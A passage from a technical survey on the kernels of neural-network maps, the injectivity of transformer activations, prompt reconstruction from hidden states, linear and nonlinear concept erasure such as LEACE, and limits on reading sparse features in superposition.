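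A matrix's individual columns don't fully show what it discards, because kernel directions usually mix coordinates. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore also measured null occupancy, which is how strongly a coordinate aligns with a matrix's effective kernel. They compared massive and ordinary coordinates on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every massive coordinate scores higher than every ordinary one. For the key matrices of four models, the difference was only 0.11 to 0.31 in erasure scores but 0.86 to 1.00 in null occupancy.

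No single matrix is responsible for the massive activations. When the researchers retrained the model with value matrices that could not have a nontrivial kernel, massive activations still developed, and the query and MLP matrices still responded weakly to them. Fixing the MLPs' input matrices at random values lowered the largest activation to 681 but did not eliminate massive activations.

### The kernel of the Jacobian

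The kernels described so far belong to single matrices. Many nonlinear steps lie between a middle layer and the token scores, so the map from one to the other has no kernel in the usual sense. The local equivalent is the kernel of its Jacobian J(h), the matrix of partial derivatives at the activation h. For a small change δ,

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + J(h)δ,

so a small step along a kernel direction leaves the output almost unchanged.

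Unlike the kernel of a fixed matrix, the kernel of a Jacobian can vary from point to point. The function f(h₁, h₂) = h₁h₂ has the Jacobian (h₂, h₁), whose kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −2) at the point (1, 2) and the multiples of (2, −1) at (2, 1). A step along the kernel is guaranteed to leave the output nearly unchanged only if the step is small. Moving from (1, 2) by t(1, −2) gives an output of (1 + t)(2 − 2t) = 2 − 2t², which is close to 2 when t is small but 0 when t = 1.

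*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to represent a whole model as a matrix by fixing its nonlinear factors, such as attention weights and normalization, at their values for one prompt. The matrix reproduces the model's output for that prompt, and it had very low rank in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But each prompt has its own matrix, so a direction that one prompt's matrix sends to zero may affect the output for another prompt.

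### Are steering vectors unique?

Steering means adding a fixed vector v to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its writing more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot reveal a single correct steering vector. If v₀ is in the kernel of J, the Jacobian of the model's output with respect to those activations, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. This is correct for one prompt, but the two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if v₀ is in the kernel of every prompt's Jacobian. There may be no such nonzero v₀, even if each Jacobian has a large kernel.

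As with the unembedding matrix, rank-nullity does not force any of these kernels to be nonzero. But Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the kernel takes up 86% to 94% of activation space in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Venkatesh and Kurapath got these figures from the covariance of activations, not from the Jacobian. They collected activations for 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix and counted its singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 in Llama, depending on the layer, and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and treated the remaining dimensions as the kernel. This measures where activations vary, not which changes affect the output. If the output is h₂, and h₁ varies widely while h₂ barely varies, the direction with almost no variance is the only one that affects the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two subspaces coincide. In *A Mathematical Theory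 of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that when Jacobians are averaged over many contexts, the directions with the largest effects can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the activation's variance.

The percentages also have problems as measures of variance. If each prompt contributed one activation, the covariance matrix had rank at most 200, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have counted as kernel whatever the activations were. The published fractions also don't match the stated formula, (d − rank)/d, which gives about 98.5% for Llama and 93% to 94% for Qwen. All six equal 1 − rank/1000.

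The behavioural tests are more informative. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and used automatic classifiers to rate the resulting text for traits such as formality and politeness. The ratings barely changed, but the token scores changed considerably, whereas a kernel direction would have left them almost unchanged. Steering Llama towards formality moved the scores by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the two distances were 113 and 118.

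Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that these shifts are smaller than the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector. But that distance also includes the effect of removing v. For formality in Llama, if the effects of v and the random vector were perpendicular and combined linearly, the distance would be √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured value was 137. The comparison therefore gives no evidence of a kernel. The tests do show that many different vectors have similar effects on a trait, as measured by a classifier.

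*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes how to measure the Jacobian's effect directly with a Jacobian–vector product, which gives the first-order change in every token score along a chosen direction without building the full matrix.

Even an accurate Jacobian would not show which directions a network depends on. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, ranked directions in a middle layer by how steeply the loss changed along them. In Mistral 7B, the top 128 of 4,096 directions accounted for over 99% of the squared gradients in the sample. Removing these 128 changed the model's predictions by only 0.06 nats, on a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Keeping only these directions changed the predictions of Mistral and two larger models by 5 to 10 nats. Gradients describe the effect of small changes,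 whereas deleting a whole component can be a large change. Removing the steepest directions may have had little effect because activations normally have only small components along them. However, the pattern was reversed in GPT-2 models, and for the larger models the 128 directions differed between the two halves of the sample.

### Inputs that share an activation

Covering large changes as well requires replacing the kernel with the set of all inputs that have the same output as x. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) calls this the generalized null set at x. For a linear map, this set is x plus the kernel, so the sets for different inputs are parallel copies of each other. For the nonlinear map h₁h₂, the set at (1, 2) is the curve h₁h₂ = 2, while the set at (1, 0) consists of both axes. The sets of a nonlinear map can differ in shape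 and size, so no single nullity describes them all.

For a language model, the inputs in such a set would be prompts that share an activation at their last position. No two prompts do, with probability one, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues mentioned earlier. A simpler case shows how so many prompts can have different activations in so few dimensions. Random weights w map each vector x in a finite list of different n-dimensional vectors to a single number, w·x. The kernel of this map has n − 1 dimensions, but two vectors x and x′ in the list get the same number only if w·(x − x′) = 0, which means w lies in the hyperplane perpendicular to x − x′. A hyperplane has no volume, so weights drawn from a normal distribution, for example, have probability zero of landing in it. The list has finitely many pairs, so the probability that any pair shares a number is also zero.

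The proof for transformers has a similar structure. The vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts. If the model's components are smooth enough, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.

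One choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts end in different tokens, the model can pass on the embedding of the last token. If they differ only at earlier positions, an attention head can copy the token from one of those positions to the last one. Randomly initialised parameters therefore give the two prompts the same activation with probability zero.

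The probability that activations coincide remains zero after any finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient step, which is also a real-analytic map of the parameters, cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the argument to every layer, but notes that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training updates, which are common in practice.

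### Finite precision

The theorem guarantees that activations differ, but not by how much. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. Much of this increase is probably because activation vectors are longer in later layers, since von Strauss found roughly constant separations across layers after correcting for length. The test described earlier for GPT-2, which appends every possible token to ten prompts, also found no collisions among about 343 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B.

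Computers store each coordinate with a limited number of bits, so some prompts must collide, meaning that they produce the same activation. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, which at 16 bits each allow 2^65,536 different values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 2^17, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations. The model accepts prompts more than 30 times as long. Using 32 bits per coordinate only doubles the length at which collisions become unavoidable. These collisions do not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers. Nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, so the argument does not show how often ordinary texts collide.

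In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations are still precise, while rounding the activations merges nearby ones.

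Longer prompts may be harder to separate. von Strauss divided the distance between two activations by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ, and found that the smallest ratios shrink as prompts get longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance itself at first grows with prompt length, then levels off. Long prompts tend to differ in more tokens, which would lower the ratio even if the distance stayed the same.

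### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's activations at every position. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. At each position, it tries tokens until one produces the stored activation, then keeps that token and moves on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V attempts, and SIPIT uses gradients to try the most promising tokens first. It tolerates noise in the activations smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

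SIPIT recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. In versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered every 10-token prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

This success is only weak evidence about how much can be read from a single activation. At each step, SIPIT already has the earlier tokens and identifies just one more, whose embedding is added into the residual stream at that position. SIPIT also runs the model to check each guess, which takes far more computation than an ordinary probe. Recovering a whole prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

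Later attempts at inversion have had similar results. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) optimised a continuous embedding at each position and converted it to a token only at the end. With GPT-2 and 10-token prompts, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, or 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens checked instead of 2,000. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was 27 to 47 times faster.

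Noise can prevent recovery of the prompt, but it makes the model's predictions less accurate. Bell recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from unaltered activations, and none after adding noise that was stronger in the coordinates to which predictions were less sensitive. Bell also tested 1,536 noise distributions against an attacker trying to pick the right prompt from a long list. None gave even moderate protection while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate.

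### Distinct but not linearly readable

A probe has its own weights, so the kernels of the network's matrices do not limit it. For example, a probe on GPT-2's final activation can give a large weight to the dozen directions that the unembedding matrix almost removes, so it may detect a variable that has almost no direct effect on the token scores. A successful probe therefore does not show that the network uses the variable.

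A linear probe may be unable to read a simple property of the input even when every input has its own activation. Suppose the inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all equally likely, and the encoder maps (x₁, x₂) to the single number x₁ + 2x₂. The activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each one identifies its input. A nonlinear readout can recover x₁ by checking whether the activation is odd, but the best linear probe has an R² of only 0.2 for x₁, compared with 0.8 for x₂. These two values add up to 1, the maximum for a one-dimensional activation here.

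The gap is much larger in real models. Because GPT-2's token embeddings are all distinct, a lookup table can compute any function of the token from its embedding. The real-valued functions of the token form a space of 50,257 dimensions, but those that linear probes can compute exactly form a subspace of at most d + 1 = 769 dimensions, where d = 768 is the embedding width and the extra dimension comes from the probe's bias term.

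Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, the information is still present in the activation. In exact arithmetic, this is true of any variable that the prompt determines, even if the network has random weights or has never computed the variable. For example, if a prompt contains a large number, an activation that identifies the prompt also determines the number's prime factors, whether or not the model can factorise it.

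## When no linear probe can detect a hidden variable

An activation can determine a variable exactly even when no linear probe predicts it better than a fixed guess. Whether a linear probe can beat that guess depends only on the average activation for each value of the variable. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved this in *LEACE* (2023) while developing a method of concept erasure, which edits activations so that probes can no longer read a chosen variable, such as a person's gender. Experiments with concept erasure also show what nonlinear probes can read when linear ones fail.

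### Equal averages

Suppose the hidden variable z has k possible values, or classes. A linear probe outputs a vector of scores, Wh + b, with one score per class, and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the true class. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error, the log loss of logistic regression and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex.

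Belrose and colleagues define linear guardedness as the condition that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

The "if" part uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class i, the probe's average loss is therefore at least the loss at its average scores, Wμᵢ + b, where μᵢ is the class's mean activation. If every class has the same mean μ, the average scores are Wμ + b in every class, so the probe's total loss is at least that of a constant prediction, and therefore at least that of the best constant prediction.

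For the "only if" part, it is enough to find one convex loss that detects unequal means. Take two classes, z = 0 and z = 1, and log loss. Start from the best constant prediction, with all the probe's weights at zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then −Cov(h, z), where Cov(h, z) lists the covariance of each activation coordinate with z. If any of these is nonzero, a small step of the weights along Cov(h, z) lowers the loss, so a linear probe beats the constant. If z equals 1 with probability p, then

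Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

so the covariances are all zero exactly when the two means are equal.

With k classes, the covariances form the cross-covariance matrix, which has a row for each activation coordinate and a column for each class. Column j is the probability of class j times the difference between the class's mean activation and the overall mean. These differences span at most k − 1 dimensions, as in the earlier example of digits. If z is a number rather than a class, zero covariance with every coordinate still means the best linear probe has an R² of 0, but the guarantee then covers only squared error.

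### The kernel's position

Applying a linear map P to the activation h, with or without adding a constant, changes the cross-covariance from Cov(h, z) to P Cov(h, z). As Belrose and colleagues point out, the new activation linearly guards z exactly when the kernel of P contains every column of Cov(h, z). If z is binary, those columns span at most one dimension, so a one-dimensional kernel that contains them is enough.

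Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates and the first stores a binary variable. A linear map that deletes only that coordinate hides the variable from every linear probe, even though its kernel is one-dimensional, while a map that deletes the other 99 has a 99-dimensional kernel and leaves the variable fully readable. If the kernel is a random k-dimensional subspace, the best linear probe has an average R² of 1 − k/100, so a 50-dimensional kernel typically removes only half of the variable's variance.

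The kernel has to contain the direction in which the class means differ, which is often not the direction of the best probe's weight vector. Let x and z be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the activation be (x, x + z). Only the second coordinate covaries with z, so the class means differ along (0, 1). But the best probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second to recover z, so its weights are (−1, 1). Projecting out (0, 1) leaves x, which is independent of z, whereas projecting out (−1, 1) leaves a multiple of 2x + z, which still predicts z with an R² of 0.2.

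An earlier method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), makes this mistake repeatedly. It fits a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the classifier's kernel, and starts again with a new classifier. *The Confidence Manifold* compares INLP with RLACE, which searches for the projection that makes the best linear probe perform as badly as possible. The probes predict whether a language model's answer was correct. Their AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In five language models, the AUC was initially between 0.77 and 0.94. Removing a single direction with RLACE reduced it to about 0.5, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

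Shrinking the direction that carries the variable, without deleting it, doesn't hide the variable from linear probes, because the map's kernel then contains only the zero vector. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows this for an invertible edit A. If a probe on the original activation has weights w, a probe on the edited activation with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and a suitable constant gives the same outputs. In practice, a strongly shrunken direction can still be hard to read because of limited data or the penalty on large weights that researchers often use when fitting probes.

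### Equal means without lost information

A representation can be linearly guarded and still contain all the information about the hidden variable. Let the activation consist of two independent signs, h₁ and h₂, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let z be their product, which is the XOR function written with signs. Then z is 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The activations average to (0, 0) for both values of z, so the best linear probe has an R² of 0, but the quadratic readout h₁h₂ recovers z exactly.

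A single coordinate can also hold two variables, only one of which is linearly readable. Let h be a sign, 1 or −1, times a magnitude, 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. Comparing h with zero gives the sign. The mean of h is 0 for both magnitudes, so h linearly guards the magnitude, although the magnitude can be computed from h².

The theorem requires a convex loss, so it does not cover accuracy, the most common way to score a probe. Suppose class 0 always has activation 0, while class 1 has activation −1 with probability 3/4 and +3 with probability 1/4. Both classes have mean 0. If the classes are equally common, assigning everything below −1/2 to class 1 is right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Thresholds also reach 75% in the XOR and magnitude examples by getting three of the four points right.

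Logistic regression doesn't find the threshold in the −1 and +3 example. Lowering the weight on h from zero improves the scores of the points at −1, but worsens the score of the point at +3 three times as fast. There are three times as many points at −1, so the effects cancel at first, and because the loss is convex, lowering the weight further can only increase it. Accuracy counts the point at +3 as one error however wrong its score is. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that AUROC, like accuracy, isn't convex. In this example, ranking inputs by −h gives an AUROC of 0.75, whereas a fitted logistic regression gives every input the same score and an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

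"No linear probe can detect z" therefore means that no linear probe fitted in the usual way, by minimising a convex loss, can detect z. A direct search for the most accurate threshold might still detect it.

### The LEACE eraser

Many linear maps have a kernel that contains the cross-covariance, including the map that sends everything to zero. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the activations least, on average, in squared distance. Their solution, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), works in three steps:

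1. Subtract the mean activation and whiten the result, which means applying a linear map that makes all directions uncorrelated and equally variable.
2. Find the component of the whitened activation that lies in the directions that covary with z.
3. Undo the whitening of that component and subtract it from the original activation.

For a binary variable, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − c · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·c),

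where μ is the mean activation, c is Cov(h, z) and w is the weight vector of the best least-squares probe. LEACE reads the variable in the direction w but makes the correction in the direction c. In the example with activation (x, x + z), it subtracts z from the second coordinate and returns (x, x). The average squared change is 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero also hides z, but the average squared change is then 2, because this also discards the part of the coordinate that x predicts.

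Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's activations for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After LEACE, logistic regression could predict gender no better than always guessing the more common gender. RLACE came close to this result but took about 100 times as long, and INLP did not reach it with a comparably small edit. After LEACE, the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it identified the correct profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalises the mean activations of men and women overall, but not within each profession, so a new classifier can still treat them differently.

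A second experiment on BERT shows that the size of the kernel is a poor guide to what it hides. The variable was a word's part of speech, with 18 possible tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that the cross-covariance could span. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a classifier still predicted the tags better than always guessing the most common one. Erasing part of speech with INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, but with LEACE the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. INLP removed so many dimensions that much of its effect may have had nothing to do with part of speech.

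Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech from the input to every layer of larger models, fitting each eraser after applying the earlier ones. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension left the loss at 0.69. An alternative eraser called SAL raised it to 3.24, which is higher than the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequencies (2.90).

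This happened even though SAL and LEACE have the same kernel when fitted to the same activations. If two linear maps have the same kernel, the output of each is a linear function of the other's, so a newly fitted linear probe can read the same variables from both. The later layers of a network are not refitted, so their output also depends on where the map sends the rest of the activation. SAL also leaves out LEACE's correction for the mean, which may explain some of the difference. He and colleagues confirmed the prediction for refitted linear probes with another eraser that has the same kernel as LEACE. The probes' AUROC differed between the two erasers by at most 0.009.

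### What remains after linear erasure

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling. They used activations from four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the sensitive variable to erase and the other was a task the activations should remain useful for. They fitted LEACE on photographs of one group of people, fitted probes for the sensitive attribute on a second group, and tested the probes on a third.

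| Probe for the erased attribute | AUROC, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| MLP, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The 0.5 follows from the theorem, so it is not evidence that the attribute is hidden in new data. Linear probes score slightly above 0.5 on new people, as one would expect from estimating the class means on a limited sample. The MLP's success shows that most of the information about these attributes survived in a form that linear probes cannot use.

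He and colleagues also asked whether probes could read the sensitive attribute among people with the same value of the task attribute, which they call conditional leakage. Here even a linear probe can succeed after perfect linear erasure. Let t be the task attribute, equal to 1 for a share q of the inputs. Within the group with task value t, let c_t be the covariance of the activation with z, μ_t the mean activation, and ρ_t the share of inputs with z = 1. Then

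Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

LEACE makes the left side zero. If t and z are associated and the mean activation still differs between the two task groups, the last term is not zero. The covariances within the groups must then cancel it, so at least one of them is also nonzero.

Suppose t and z are binary variables that each equal 1 half the time and agree in 75% of cases, and the activation is the single number h = 2t − z. The mean of h is 1/2 whether z is 0 or 1, so no linear probe detects z in the whole population. But among inputs with t = 0, h is 0 when z = 0 and −1 when z = 1, and among those with t = 1, the corresponding values are 2 and 1. Within either group, a threshold on h separates z = 0 from z = 1 perfectly.

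This effect was present but modest in the CelebA data. For CLIP, one of the four vision models, a logistic regression that also received the task attribute reached an AUROC of 0.579 within groups, or 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs. The better of the logistic and MLP probes reached 0.860 to 0.900 across the four models, so most of the conditional leakage was nonlinear.

The same team also examined 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive variable was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After linear erasure with LEACE, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of an MLP fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Much of the treatment history was still readable, since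 the better of a linear and an MLP probe could detect tubes within the diagnosis groups with an AUROC of 0.771.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, whose kernel contains c₀ and c₁, the covariances within the two groups, instead of the overall covariance. This kernel needs at most two dimensions. TC-LEACE restored the linear diagnosis probe to 0.865 and left conditional leakage about the same, at 0.767. The remaining leakage came mainly from nonlinear probes and from the small number of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung. When the researchers fitted both erasers on the images they later probed, logistic regression detected tubes within the two diagnosis groups with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. However, TC-LEACE does not hide tubes from a linear probe over the whole population. On CelebA, where most pairs are weakly associated,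 its advantage for the task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Some erasers can add information about the variable. One method for medical images subtracts the average effect of the sensitive variable from each activation, using that variable's known value. Suppose the activation is just t, with t and z associated as before, so it carries no information about z beyond t. The mean of t is 3/4 when z = 1 and 1/4 when z = 0. Subtracting these means gives a different value for each of the four combinations of t and z, so the new activation determines z completely. In the X-ray data, this method raised an MLP's AUROC for chest tubes within diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited activations.

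A probe over the whole population can miss such leakage, so *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests edited activations with an MLP and with a separate linear probe within each task class.

### Erasing against nonlinear probes

The theorem about equal means also applies to a nonlinear probe that computes a weighted sum of fixed features φ(h) of the activation, such as all products of two coordinates. Such a probe cannot outperform a constant prediction under a convex loss if and only if φ(h) has the same mean in every class. In the XOR example, h has the same mean in every class, but h₁h₂ does not. To hide z from every possible probe, the means must be equal for every choice of φ. This requires the activation to have the same distribution in every class, which makes it statistically independent of z.

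Some earlier nonlinear erasers chose one φ and applied linear erasure to φ(h). This protects only against probes that are linear in those features, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Newer methods try to match the full distributions.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) keeps the eraser linear. Its method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection of a chosen rank that makes the class distributions as similar as possible, and it works best after an initial linear erasure. For BERT representations of biographies, the projection had to be reduced to rank 50 to bring an MLP's accuracy on gender close to the majority rate, leaving a kernel with 718 of the 768 dimensions. LEACE needs only a one-dimensional kernel to prevent linear probes from detecting gender. LEOPARD's larger kernel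 also removed much of the information that identified people's professions.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small neural networks to reduce the statistical dependence between activation and variable while preserving other information. In experiments on gender and on race (inferred from dialect), it reduced the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes to near the majority rate. With the best earlier method they tested, accuracy stayed 8 to 14 percentage points above that rate.

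Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress the activation into 512 numbers that are independent of z, and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from those numbers and z. Because the decoder is given z, the 512 numbers don't need to encode it. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the numbers are independent of z, they retain as much information about the activation as any representation independent of z can. The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of z, which is not true of profession and gender. It also does not show that training achieves perfect reconstruction and independence.

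The table compares results for BERT's biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

| Eraser | Source of the figures | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, rank 150 | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, rank 50 | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 54.1% | 54.1% |
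| Obliviator, without profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The two teams used different probes, so small differences between their gender figures mean little. Simai and colleagues used networks with five hidden layers, trained each three times and reported the highest accuracy. Their results also varied between language models. With Llama 3.2 1B, gender accuracy was still about 63% at the setting where profession accuracy stayed at 81%.

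Probe accuracy near the majority-class rate does not prove that a variable is independent of the representation, because the probe may have failed to find the information. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with toxicity in activations from Qwen2.5 7B. After an invertible edit that matched the classes' means and covariances, newly fitted probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8% before the edit. Reversing the edit raised accuracy to 84.9%. An invertible map has a trivial kernel and cannot remove information, so the lower accuracy after the edit largely reflected the limits of the probes.

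Full independence from z would not prevent leakage within subgroups either. If t and z are independent fair coin flips and the activation records only whether they agree, the activation is independent of z, but anyone who also knows t can work out z. He and colleagues prove that when t and z are associated, any activation that is independent of z but still informative about t must leak some information about z once t is known.

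Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can hide a variable from every nonlinear probe while preserving the rest of the activation. They suspect that erasing a variable is at least as hard as reading it, and an activation could in principle contain the variable in encrypted form.

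## Reading more features than there are dimensions

For uncorrelated variables, the R² values of linear probes add up to at most d. But many features that researchers probe for are yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text mentions cats, and a probe for one of these only has to put its output on the correct side of a threshold. For such properties, whether d dimensions can hold more than d readable features depends on which combinations of features occur.

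### When every combination can occur

Let z be a vector of m features, each 0 or 1, and let the encoder be linear, h = Az, where A has columns a₁, …, a_m. The probe for feature i predicts that the feature is present when bᵢ·h exceeds a threshold tᵢ. If B is the matrix with columns b₁, …, b_m, then M = BᵀA has entries Mᵢⱼ = bᵢ·aⱼ, the amount that feature j adds to bᵢ·h when it is present.

Suppose that all 2^m combinations occur and every probe is always right. With feature i on, its probe gives its lowest output when every other feature with a negative entry in row i is also on. With feature i off, it gives its highest output when every feature with a positive entry is on. Therefore

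Mᵢᵢ − (total size of the negative entries) > tᵢ ≥ (total of the positive entries),

where both totals leave out Mᵢᵢ itself. Rearranging shows that Mᵢᵢ is larger than the sum of |Mᵢⱼ| over all j ≠ i. A matrix with this property in every row is strictly diagonally dominant.

The kernel of such a matrix contains only the zero vector. Suppose that Mv = 0 for some nonzero v, and let vᵢ be its largest entry in absolute value. In row i of this equation, Mᵢᵢvᵢ and the other terms Mᵢⱼvⱼ, with j ≠ i, sum to zero. But the other terms add up to at most |vᵢ| times the sum of |Mᵢⱼ| in absolute value, which is less than Mᵢᵢ|vᵢ|, so they cannot cancel Mᵢᵢvᵢ. M therefore has rank m. Since M = BᵀA and A has only d rows, the rank of M is also at most d, so d ≥ m.

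The same bound also applies to probes that give approximate values instead of yes or no. If a weighted sum always differs from the correct 0 or 1 by less than 1/2, a threshold at 1/2 turns it into the right yes-or-no answer.

The bound holds even if the encoder is nonlinear. If d < m, the m weight vectors are linearly dependent, so some coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, satisfy c₁b₁ + … + c_m b_m = 0. The sum of cᵢ(bᵢ·h − tᵢ) over all the probes is then the same for every activation h. But every term is at least 0 for the input whose active features are exactly those with cᵢ > 0, and at most 0 for the input whose active features are exactly those with cᵢ < 0. At least one of these two sums is nonzero, so they cannot be equal, which contradicts the sum being the same for every h.

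Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, reach the same bound with a 1965 result by Cover, which counts the yes/no patterns that a set of linear classifiers can produce. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three probes on two dimensions cannot produce all eight combinations of three features. With m thresholded probes on d dimensions, the maximum is C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) patterns, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of m. For 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, this is less than 2^4,700, a negligible share of the 2^10,000 combinations. But only about 2^60 combinations have five or fewer active features, so the count does not rule out reading all 10,000 features if few are active at once.

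### Sparse features and superposition

Most possible features are probably absent from any given text. For example, a headline about a tennis final involves neither algebraic geometry nor cats. An input is k-sparse if at most k of its features are active. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which sparsity makes workable. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, small trained networks represent more features than their width when the features are sparse, but a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that its value can be read despite interference from the others.

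Interference is the sum of the terms Mᵢⱼzⱼ with j ≠ i in the output of probe i. If every combination of features can occur, Mᵢᵢ has to outweigh all the other entries in its row. If only k-sparse inputs occur, Mᵢᵢ has to outweigh only the k largest positive entries and the k − 1 largest negative ones. M can then have a nontrivial kernel, and d can be much smaller than m.

Garg and colleagues worked out how much smaller the number of dimensions can be than the number of features, m. With linear representation alone, where h = Az but the readout can be any function, order k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly. They proved that linear accessibility requires many more dimensions. Linear probes need nearly k² log m dimensions to recover every k-sparse list of values between −1 and 1 to within a fixed error ε.

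### Enough dimensions for every sparse input

The proof that order k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each feature gets a column whose d entries are 1/√d or −1/√d at random, and this column is also its probe. Each column has length 1, and the dot product of two different columns is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the absolute value of this dot product exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of columns, so if d is at least 4 ln(m)/μ², some choice of columns keeps the absolute value of every pair's dot product at or below μ.

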